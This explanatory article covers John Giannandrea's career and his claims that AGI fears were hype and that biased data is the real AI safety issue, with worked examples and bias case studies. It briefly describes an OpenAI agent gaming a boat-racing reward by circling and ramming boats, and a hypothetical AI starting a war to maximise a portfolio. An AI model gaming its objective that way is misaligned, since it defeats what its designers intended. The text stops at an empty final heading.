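# John Giannandrea's public statements on general AI, biased training data and machine learning at Apple

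## John Giannandrea's career and the terms of the debate

John Giannandrea is a software engineer from Bridge of Allan, Scotland, who ran search and artificial intelligence (AI) at Google and then, from 2018, machine learning and AI strategy at Apple. He left Apple in April 2026. In those jobs he took three public positions on AI. In September 2017 he called fears of imminent human-level AI hype. That autumn he said the real safety question was biased training data, and in 2020 he argued that machine learning works best on the user's own device. All three positions concern machine learning, which means building software by fitting a model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

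### Career

In most of his early jobs, Giannandrea tried to get computers to answer people. *Meet Google's artificial intelligence chief*, a Fortune magazine profile (Rao, 2015), begins at General Magic, a 1990s spin-off from Apple, where he worked on an early personal assistant. The device resembled a smartphone and failed because the public internet it needed did not yet exist. He then worked as a chief technologist at Netscape, the web browser company, before co-founding Tellme, which let customers phone a number and ask aloud for sports scores. Recognising words turned out to be a small part of the problem. In 2005 he founded Metaweb, which catalogued the connections between things in the world as well as between words.

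Google bought Metaweb in 2010. Giannandrea then led Google's work on the Knowledge Graph, the database used for the box beside search results that directly answers queries such as "Sergey Brin's net worth". By October 2015 he was head of machine learning, and Rao reported that more than 100 Google teams were working with his group, up from a handful a year earlier.

In February 2016 Google's head of search, Amit Singhal, announced his retirement, and Giannandrea replaced him. Fortune (2016) saw the choice as a sign of how important AI had become to Google. Google also folded its research division into search, according to Engadget's *Google's new head of search is an AI research leader* (2016). The combined post lasted a little over two years. Google split search and AI again when Giannandrea stepped down, as SiliconANGLE's *Google's search and AI chief John Giannandrea steps down* (2018)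 reported on April 2, 2018. Ben Gomes took over search and Jeff Dean AI.

A day later the news broke that he was going to Apple. In *Apple Just Poached Google’s AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter*, Meyer (2018) wrote that Apple's voice assistant, Siri, lagged behind its rivals from Google and Amazon. Meyer also wrote that Apple's policy of not exploiting its customers' information, which it used as a selling point, won it credit on privacy but left it with less training data. In December Apple (2018) named Giannandrea to its executive team as a senior vice president in charge of Siri, AI strategy across all its products, and Core ML, the company's toolkit for putting machine learning into apps.

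Giannandrea lost responsibility for Siri on March 20, 2025. The fullest account is a Bloomberg report, which Deccan Chronicle reprinted as *Apple Shuffles AI Executive Ranks in Bid to Turn Around Siri*. Apple had announced a more capable Siri the previous June and advertised it on television for months to sell the iPhone 16, though the technology was not ready. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the chief executive, Tim Cook, had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to deliver products. Cook put Mike Rockwell, who had led the Vision Pro headset, in charge of Siri. Apple declined to comment.

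The same report includes several points in Giannandrea's defence. Three other executives had already run Siri, and its engineering problems predated his arrival. He had also recruited well-known AI researchers to a company that had few, and had combined its scattered AI teams into one division. Nusca (2025), in *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership*, blamed the company as a whole, which he thought had "long ago miscalculated how big and how fast" AI would get. That complaint comes close to what Giannandrea said in 2017, though Nusca was not writing about those statements.

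In April 2025, Gurman (2025) reported in *Apple to strip secret robotics unit from AI chief* that the robotics team would move to the hardware division and that Giannandrea had lost hundreds of engineers since January. He still ran most of Apple's AI work, including the underlying models. On December 1, Apple (2025) announced that he was stepping down and would stay as an adviser until he retired in the spring. Amar Subramanya, who came from Microsoft after 16 years at Google, took over the models, the research and the safety testing. Cook thanked Giannandrea for "building and advancing our AI work". Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) was harsher, putting Apple's entry into generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, two years behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

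Giannandrea's last week at Apple was the week of April 15, 2026, when a final block of his shares vested, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Chief John Giannandrea Departs This Week* (2026). MacRumors was relaying Gurman, who blamed the tenure's poor results on a small inner circle that runs Apple and leaves outsiders little power to change it. Two weeks later, Konrad (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Giannandrea would work part-time for CuspAI, a company in Cambridge, England, that uses AI to find new materials, and would help it open an office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Konrad cited three unnamed sources, and CuspAI and Giannandrea declined to comment.

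The end of Giannandrea's job at Apple is very weak evidence about whether human-level AI was close in 2017 or whether biased data is the main danger, because a late voice assistant has no bearing on either question. It is somewhat more relevant to the case for on-device machine learning, because he was responsible for products built that way, though a badly run project and a bad idea can look much the same from outside.

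### Training, inference and general intelligence

Software that reads handwritten digits illustrates what the arguments are about. A scanner divides the image of each digit into a grid of 28 by 28 dots and records the amount of ink in each dot, which gives 784 numbers. A very simple model multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a score. It does this once for each digit from 0 to 9, using a different set of weights and a different constant each time. The model therefore has 7,840 weights and ten constants, or 7,850 adjustable numbers in total. These numbers are arbitrary at the start, so the model's first answers are worthless.

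Training is the process that sets them. Someone collects tens of thousands of scanned digits and labels each with the right answer. These labelled scans are the training data, the examples to which the programmers fit the model. For each scan the program converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1, compares them with the label, and adjusts every weight by a small amount:

change in weight = η × (y − p) × x

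Here x is the ink in the dot that the weight multiplies, and p is the probability the model gave to the weight's digit. The value of y is 1 if that digit is the right answer and 0 if not, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose the scan shows a 7, and the model gives a probability of 0.2 to "7" and 0.6 to "1". Wherever there is ink, the weights for "7" go up in proportion to 0.8 and the weights for "1" go down in proportion to 0.6. The model would then do slightly better on the same scan. After many passes through the data, a model this simple gets roughly nine in ten new digits right.

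No one wrote down what a 7 looks like. The model learned only from examples, so a gap in the examples becomes a fault in the model. If all the sevens came from Americans, who seldom put a bar through the stem, the model would tend to misread the barred sevens common in continental Europe, even though every step of its arithmetic was correct. Giannandrea's argument about bias starts from this dependence on examples.

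Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change, on new input to get an output. The program works out ten sums for a new scan, and the highest score is the answer. This takes 7,840 multiplications, which a phone does in a tiny fraction of a second. Training needs the whole collection of examples and a great deal of repeated calculation, while inference needs only the weights and the new scan. A company can therefore train a model in a data centre and copy the weights to its customers' phones, where the software can read handwriting without sending it elsewhere. A phone can easily run a model with 7,850 weights, but the large models of the 2020s have billions, and for its later products Apple had to consider whether a phone has enough memory and battery to run them.

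The digit reader is also a good example of narrow skill. Given the letter A, it will return a digit, because it can return nothing else. Much more impressive systems had the same limit. In May 2016, on a panel at Google I/O, Google's developer conference, Giannandrea pointed out that AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go in Korea, could not play chess or even tic-tac-toe. It lacked what researchers call transfer learning, the ability to learn something in one domain and apply it in another. Giannandrea counted this among the field's big open problems.

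Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, rather than skill at particular tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A digit reader is obviously far from AGI, but there is no sharp line between narrow and general AI, and this causes much of the trouble in judging old forecasts. A model trained to predict text can also translate, summarise and write programs, without a separate system for each. Two people can agree on everything such a model does and still disagree about how far it is from AGI.

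### Views on record before September 2017

Two years before he dismissed fears of AGI, Giannandrea told Rao, "I think computers are remarkably dumb," and added, "A computer is like a 4-year-old child." He said the "holy grail" was for a computer to understand language and summarise it.

The two remarks do not fit together very well. A four-year-old is not dumb by the standards of 2015 software, and Giannandrea knew it. On the 2016 panel he observed that learning systems typically needed hundreds of thousands or millions of labelled examples, while a small child needs very few. By that measure, the comparison overstated what computers could do. Four-year-olds also grow up quickly and on a known schedule, so a listener who took the comparison seriously might have concluded that adult intelligence was about fifteen years off. Giannandrea probably meant only that computers were limited and needed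 a lot of teaching. That was a reasonable description of the machines of the day, but it contains no rate of progress, so it cannot support a claim about how long anything would take.

On the 2016 panel, Giannandrea said the field was in an "AI spring", with error rates in speech and image recognition falling fast, and was perhaps a little over-hyped as a result. Asked when summer would come, he proposed testing whether a computer could read a paragraph of English, understand it, and write a different paragraph with the same meaning. He regarded language and dialogue as the great unsolved problem of computer science, and said that no existing system could write a shorter version of an article. Language models now do both routinely, so by his test summer arrived within a decade.

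An audience member asked about the fear of AI, citing Elon Musk's remark about summoning a demon. Giannandrea replied that researchers doubted AI would create better AI at an exponential rate, and that superintelligence was a concern for decades from now. He added that some researchers did study AI safety, that the work was important, and that Google supported it. Another questioner asked whether human prejudice would find its way into machine learning. He agreed that this was a risk and said it depended on choosing the training data carefully. He had therefore expressed both of the opinions that drew attention in 2017 by the spring of 2016, though in less quotable terms.

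Giannandrea said that technology should augment the human intellect, not replace it, an idea he credited to Doug Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. He said this in the September 2017 stage appearance, which Peters excerpts in *Meet Apple’s new SVP for ML and AI (video)*, but the attitude fits his whole career. Rao reports that he often cited the computer in *Star Trek*, which answers Captain Kirk's questions intelligently and leaves Kirk in command. A telephone line that reads out scores and a search engine that states a fact are simpler versions of that computer.

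Engelbart's idea about what engineers ought to build does not settle what they will be able to build. Someone could hold it and still expect AGI within five years. That person would have good reason to be alarmed, because a machine with the full range of human abilities could replace people even if its makers intended it as a tool. Giannandrea's calm depended on a separate, factual belief that progress was practical and piecemeal.

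### Remarks made for an employer

All of this comes from short stage remarks and press interviews. Giannandrea published no paper or essay that sets out his views in full. The Fortune profile is about one magazine page, the three speakers on the 2016 panel shared half an hour before questions, and the video of the 2017 appearance runs 21 minutes. When Apple promoted Giannandrea, Peters wrote that the public had seen little of him in eight years at Google and even less since. Nobody in these settings pressed him for a definition of AGI, a probability or a date more exact than "decades". Anyone testing his arguments therefore has to supply some missing steps, and risks holding him to a precise claim he did not make.

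He also had a commercial interest in what he said, as an executive first at Google and then at Apple. Google was putting machine learning into search, photos and a new voice assistant, and had good reason to want the public at ease with it. When asked about fear of AI in 2016, Giannandrea cited a Google feature that shows how busy a coffee shop is, and said it did not seem scary. Apple sold devices and advertised privacy, and in 2020 he made the case for machine learning on devices in a joint interview with Bob Borchers, an Apple marketing executive. This interest does not make his claims false, and he had spent years close to the technology, which most of his critics had not. But executives seldom volunteer the strongest objections to their company's products on stage, and he was likely to leave them out too.

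## September 2017: the claim that fears of general AI were hype

Giannandrea gave his best-known opinion of AGI on September 19, 2017, at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. Frederic Lardinois interviewed him, according to insideHPC's *Making Computers Smarter with Google's AI chief John Giannandrea*. Giannandrea said there was a "huge amount of unwarranted hype around AI right now" and that some people were unreasonably concerned that AGI would arrive soon. "I just see no evidence that we're on the cusp of this," he said in the excerpts Peters transcribed. In the same answer, he called machine learning and AI "extremely important" and said they would revolutionise many industries.

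When asked about his 2015 comparison with a four-year-old, Giannandrea took part of it back. "They're not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *Google's head of artificial intelligence is not concerned*, which credits TechCrunch for the quotation.

In the remark that made headlines, Giannandrea called it "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" for people to leap ahead to a superhuman intelligence and the ethical issues it would raise. Huddleston (2017), in *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'*, ended the quotation at "irresponsible". Manning, in *Google's A.I. Chief Claps Back at Elon Musk's A.I. Doomsday Predictions*, printed the rest of the sentence, in which Giannandrea explained that people who do not understand the technology get very concerned and lose sight of its positive effects. The shorter quotation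 makes him seem to call the idea itself irresponsible, when he was complaining about its effect on the public.

### The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg

Giannandrea named no one, but reporters took him to mean Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk had been arguing about AI with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, for almost three years. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's home in November 2014 where the Facebook side tried and failed to talk Musk out of his fears.

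The argument became public in July 2017, when Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Zuckerberg said in a live video that it was "pretty irresponsible" to drum up doomsday scenarios. Musk answered on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Zuckerberg then wrote a post about the promise of AI, in which he mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a computer vision conference (Vanian, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*). Two months later, Giannandrea took Zuckerberg's side in nearly the same words.

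His point about AGI did not really answer Musk, though. Vanian recounts one of Musk's examples, in which an AI told only to maximise the value of an investment portfolio buys defence stocks and starts a war. Musk had also recently tweeted that the global race to develop AI was the "most likely cause" of a third world war, according to EghtesadOnline's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover* (2017), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The first danger comes from a badly chosen goal and the second from rivalry between countries. Neither warning includes a date for AGI, so a lack of evidence that AGI is close does not refute them.

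### The argument in steps

Giannandrea's remarks amount to an argument of four steps:

1. Current AI systems are less general than a four-year-old child.
2. No known technique makes AGI imminent.
3. Alarm about AGI is therefore unwarranted.
4. Spreading the alarm is borderline irresponsible, because it frightens people who do not know the technology.

He did not set it out this way on stage, and the claim about techniques expands on his remark that he saw no evidence of being "on the cusp".

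The comparison with a child was fair in 2017 but, like the 2015 version, it didn't show how fast AI was progressing. Giannandrea based his claim that AGI was not imminent on his own view of the field, where he saw "very practical and applied progress". His view deserves some weight because he was an expert.

The conclusion that alarm is unwarranted conflates three questions: when AGI will come, how dangerous it would be, and whether to prepare for it early. A distant date answers only the first. It counts against the fear that AGI will arrive within a few years, but someone who thinks AGI will be dangerous whenever it comes can accept the distant date and stay worried.

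Giannandrea said little about the danger itself. Manning quotes him saying that powerful technologies "have unintended consequences and can be used for good and evil", and takes him to mean that the ethical problems depend on the people operating them. Metz gives an example that does not fit that view. OpenAI, the research laboratory Musk had helped to found, trained a system to score as many points as it could in a boat-racing game. It did so by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Nobody had used the system for evil, but its designers had rewarded points when they wanted it to race.

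Giannandrea was more moderate about preparation than the headlines suggested. The Bloomberg report says he pointed out that Google had invested in AI safety and ethics, and quotes him objecting to "the hype and the sound bites". A person can consistently support safety research and dislike public alarm. But calling the alarm irresponsible requires some sign that it did harm, and he doesn't give one in any of the reports. Zuckerberg did name a possible harm. According to Metz, he feared that panic could threaten the benefits of self-driving cars and AI health care. There was not much sign of that in 2017, when, according to Huddleston, Facebook was about to open its fourth AI laboratory.

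### What researchers thought at the time

A survey of people who did know the technology had covered all three questions. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered in May and June 2016. The main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a more demanding standard than most definitions of AGI. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061, and 10% within nine years, or by 2025.

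Those dates varied with respondents' backgrounds and the wording of the question. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected the milestone in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. Some respondents were asked a logically similar question, about when machines could take over every occupation, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance only after 122 years. They had first given dates for a series of single jobs, which may have pushed their final answer back. Even so, the 77-year gap between the two versions of the question suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

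The median respondent gave a 5% chance that such machines would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction, and another 10% chance that the effect would be bad on balance. The survey also quoted part of an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that highly advanced AI might pose a risk. About 70% said the argument pointed to a problem that was at least moderately important, but 63% said working on that problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

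Giannandrea was therefore in the mainstream on timing, and many of his colleagues would have shared his lack of urgency. His claim that the worry came from people who did not understand the technology looks weaker, because researchers who did understand it put the chance of catastrophe at about one in twenty. Metz reports that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told a conference in March 2018 that worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. The same figures count against that claim. Only 21% of those contacted replied, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. However, the invitation did not mention the subject, and respondents and non-respondents differed little in seniority or country of origin.

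### Yudkowsky and Russell on waiting for a sign

Within weeks of the Disrupt talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published an essay on why such reassurances carry little information. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay, which was aimed at heads of AI laboratories in general.

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 psychology experiment. Groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room, and five of the eight groups did nothing. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned calm. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AGI will have no such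 alarm, that every sign of it will be open to dispute, and that people who wait for agreement will act too late.

Yudkowsky also lists the reasons experts usually give for thinking AGI is decades away: they do not know how to build it, their present work is very hard, and they see every day how stupid current systems are. Giannandrea's remark at Disrupt that computers are "pretty dumb" is an example of the last reason. Yudkowsky replies that things look much the same to an expert whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. More recently, according to Metz, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, said a machine that could play Go at a professional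 level was unlikely, and Google's DeepMind laboratory revealed one two weeks later.

How much "I see no evidence" should reassure anyone depends on how often evidence shows up in advance. Take the survey's 10% chance of human-level machines within nine years, and assume for simplicity that experts never see false signs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives:

chance it is near, given no sign = (0.10 × m) / (0.10 × m + 0.90)

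Here m is the chance that experts would miss the signs if the machines were near. If m is 0.1, the fact that experts see no signs lowers the probability that the machines are near from 10% to about 1%. If m is 0.8, the probability falls only to about 8%. Giannandrea's argument requires m to be low, but Yudkowsky's examples suggest it is high.

But Yudkowsky chose those examples because the experts were wrong. A fair estimate of m would also count the many times experts saw no sign and nothing happened. He concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it was. The essay gives good reason to distrust confident predictions that AGI is far off, but it does not show that AGI is likely to come soon. His better evidence comes from a conference panel, where famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident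 AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two offered anything, and both sounded tentative.

Russell's case for early preparation does not depend on when general AI will arrive. In Yudkowsky's retelling, if astronomers spotted a spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. The comparison assumes that the arrival is certain and that early work would be useful, and most of the surveyed researchers doubted that early work was the best use of time. But it does show that a distant arrival is not enough reason to put off preparing. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, took roughly Russell's position in 2018. He told Metz that Musk and Zuckerberg both held extreme views, that the threat had not arrived, and that people should use the calm "to prepare for when things get serious". Giannandrea could have said the same at Disrupt without changing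 his own view of when general AI would arrive.

### The Transformer

Three months before the Disrupt talk, Google researchers had published the design behind today's large language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, called it the Transformer. Most earlier translation systems read a sentence one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the one before. The Transformer relates every word to every other word at once, using a calculation called attention:

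Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The program computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query (a row of Q), a key (K) and a value (V). It multiplies a word's query by the keys of all the words to get scores, then divides the scores by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The word's new representation is the weighted average of all the values, so the representation of "it" can depend heavily on the noun it refers to, even if that noun is far away in the sentence. Because the program no longer has to process the words one after another, many chips can share the training, which later made very large models practical.

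The paper reported a score of 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, for English to German, more than two points above the previous best. The largest model had 213 million adjustable numbers and took three and a half days to train on eight chips. The design also did well at parsing grammar with little adjustment, which was a hint of generality. The researchers planned to try it on images, audio and video, but did not mention AGI.

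All eight authors did the work at Google Brain or Google Research, and they probably belonged to Giannandrea's organisation in the broad sense. His post had included Google's research division since 2016, and Google (2018) called the Brain team "one part of the overall Google AI effort". But Healthcare Innovation's *Google veteran Jeff Dean takes over as company's AI chief* says Giannandrea oversaw the development of AI products and lists Google Brain as a pure research organisation. Neither account states whom the Brain team reported to in 2017.

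One of the most important signs of what was coming may have been in Giannandrea's own department when he said he saw no evidence. In 2017 it looked like a better translation system, so it would be unfair to blame him for missing it. The episode supports Yudkowsky's claim that people recognise such signs only afterwards.

### The claim in 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers, so the time horizon is a weaker measure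 of other human abilities.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to The Free Press Journal. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported. Forecasts of an early date can also slip. In May 2023 Hassabis had already said that human-level AI could be "just a few years" off (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*).

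The comparison with a four-year-old now holds up better in some areas than in others. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), some models overlook an animal hidden in zigzag stripes, or wrongly report that a person glancing away is looking at them. A small child might do better on some of these tasks. But no four-year-old could do a day of skilled programming, so "not nearly as general purpose" no longer describes the difference well.

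Giannandrea was right that AGI was not imminent, if "imminent" means within about five years. Nobody had built AGI by 2022, and in late 2026 Hassabis and Legg were still forecasting it. The most alarmed predictions of 2017, taken literally, were wrong, and he deserves credit for saying so.

His dismissal of the worry holds up less well. If Legg is right, a minimal form of AGI will arrive little more than ten years after the Disrupt talk. That is not long to work on a problem that three-quarters of the surveyed researchers rated at least as hard as others in their field. Giannandrea could not have known how fast progress would be, and he may have changed his mind since. But there was reason for concern even without knowing this. In the survey, published four months before he spoke, the average estimates were a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2025 and a 5% chance that such machines would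 turn out extremely badly. Multiplying the two is crude, since they are different kinds of average, but it gives roughly a one-in-200 chance of setting off a catastrophe within nine years. Someone could accept that figure, agree with Giannandrea that AGI was probably not close, and still think the worry was responsible.

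## Autumn 2017: the claim that biased data is the real safety question

Soon after the Disrupt talk, Giannandrea said before a Google conference on people and AI that "the real safety question, if you want to call it that," is that systems given biased data will be biased. MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots* printed the remarks. He wanted developers to be open about their training data and to look for hidden biases in it. If someone offers a black-box system for medical decisions, and the customer cannot inspect its workings or training data, "I wouldn't trust it", he said. He thought biased data deserved more attention than superintelligence, which he said had received "way too much airtime", since he saw no sign that it was imminent.

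Someone can accept that biased data does harm but doubt that it is the main danger, or that opening up the data would cure it. MIT Technology Review pointed out that Google had its own reason to care about bias, because it was selling machine-learning tools that people with little expertise could use, and they might not notice bias in their data.

### How a model learns past discrimination

Algorithmic bias is a systematic error or disadvantage that a model's outputs impose on some group. The digit reader that misread barred sevens had a gap in its training examples, but a model can also learn to discriminate when its training records leave no one out.

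A hypothetical employer has records of 2,000 past applicants. Half live in the north of a city and half in the south, where most of the city's ethnic minority lives. In each half, 500 applicants passed a skills test. Managers hired 300 of those who passed in the north but only 150 in the south, and they hired nobody who failed. The employer fits a model to these records to predict whom the managers would hire. The model's inputs include applicants' test results and which half of the city they live in, but not their ethnicity.

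1. Early in training, the model relies on the test alone. It gives everyone who passed a 45% chance, because managers hired 450 of those 1,000 people.
2. Among southerners who passed, managers hired only 30%. The error (y − p) therefore averages 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, and training lowers the weight on living in the south.
3. Among northerners who passed, the error averages +0.15, which pushes their predicted chance up.
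4. The adjustments stop when the model gives northerners who passed 60% and southerners who passed 30%, because the average error in each group is then zero.
5. The employer interviews the applicants with the highest predictions. Southerners go to the back of the queue with the same test results, and the new decisions become the next round of training data.

The problem is that the model accurately predicts the managers' behaviour, so more records from the same managers would only confirm the pattern. Deleting the district from the records might not help either, because if southerners mostly went to certain schools, training could put a similar weight on those schools. Giannandrea was right about this mechanism, and his remedy would work here because anyone who compared hiring rates by district would find the problem in minutes.

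### A health algorithm that predicted cost

In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of the kind of product Giannandrea had warned about. They analysed commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

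Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and was about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that probably include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill they were. When the researchers simulated a version without this gap, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

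The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training method, and changed only what the model predicted, from cost to a mixture of cost and health. By their measure, the bias fell by 84%.

Obermeyer and colleagues count the target as part of the data, and by that definition Giannandrea's statement still holds. But the cost figures were correct, and a search for mistakes or missing patients would have found nothing, because the fault was the decision to treat cost as a measure of need. The case supports him more clearly on openness. The researchers could identify the cause only because they had the software's inputs, outputs and target, which outsiders rarely get. The check need not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial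 Biases* describes a method for finding the least biased target and tests it on health-cost data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

### LeCun and Gebru

In June 2020, Yann LeCun, by then Facebook's chief AI scientist, started a public argument by writing on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", a sentence very like Giannandrea's. He was responding to PULSE, a program released by Duke University researchers that sharpens blurred pictures of faces and had turned Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun explained that the training photographs mostly showed white people, and that the same system would make everyone look African if its photographs came from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

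The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the exchange. LeCun replied that he had been talking about PULSE, and he listed other causes of bias: the design of the input features, the model's structure, its training objective and how people deploy it. He still thought data was the main cause in modern systems. Engineers used to choose a program's features by hand and could build their own assumptions into them, whereas newer models learn features from raw inputs. His critics replied that engineers still choose the objective. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued, without offering an experiment, that even with photographs of the whole American population, the faces might differ depending on whether training minimised the average or the median error.

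LeCun was at least partly right about PULSE. Its makers also blamed unbalanced data. Even when they trained it on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, according to The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*.

Gebru's objection extended beyond this one program. VentureBeat quotes her telling other researchers that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society. A face-recognition system that works equally well on everyone can still harm one group if the police use it mostly on that group. Jeff Dean, who had taken over Google's AI work from Giannandrea, also urged people to recognise that bias goes beyond data.

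LeCun's defence works for Giannandrea too, because neither man said that data was the only cause. But Giannandrea's advice to developers covered only data, and a developer who followed it could miss a bad target or a harmful use.

### COMPAS and accurate data

A harder problem arises when the data are accurate and the target is reasonable. MIT Technology Review illustrated Giannandrea's point with COMPAS, a product from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Its workings were secret. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores for Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It then checked public records for new arrests over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results, with a score of 5 or more counted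 as higher risk:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the software was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a higher-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way for each. It also complained that ProPublica had inflated the false alarms by combining medium and high scores. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the gap widened, and Black defendants were three times as likely to be falsely rated high risk.

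Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the figures constrain one another:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool wrongly rates high risk.
- p is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
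- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rates low risk.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% for two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 50% reoffend. The tool correctly flags 300 of those 500 people as high-risk, and since 60% of its high-risk ratings are correct, it must also flag 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 30% reoffend. The tool correctly flags 180 of those 300 people and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 17%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second, even though every record is accurate and the tool treats a given score the same way in both groups.

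Better data cannot remove this conflict unless it makes prediction perfect or shows that the groups reoffend at the same rate. Otherwise, someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, while keeping the PPV equal, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Allowing the PPV to differ somewhat, for instance with a different cut-off for each group, makes the false positive rates much easier to equalize. Courts might object to different cut-offs by race, but that is a legal and moral question that searching the training data will not answer.

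Biased data may still explain part of the gap. The records show arrests rather than crimes, and in the FBI figures Chouldechova cites, police had solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch offenders from one group more often, that group's recorded reoffending rate and scores will be too high. Giannandrea's warning applies to that part of the gap. But Chouldechova's paper came out in February 2017, months before he spoke, so researchers already knew that clean data would not be enough.

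COMPAS also shows that outsiders can find a disparity without seeing any training data, since ProPublica needed only the scores and whether defendants were later charged with new crimes. Giannandrea asked for disclosure and for a search of the data, but he did not mention publishing a system's error rates for each group, which may be the more useful demand.

### What Apple discloses

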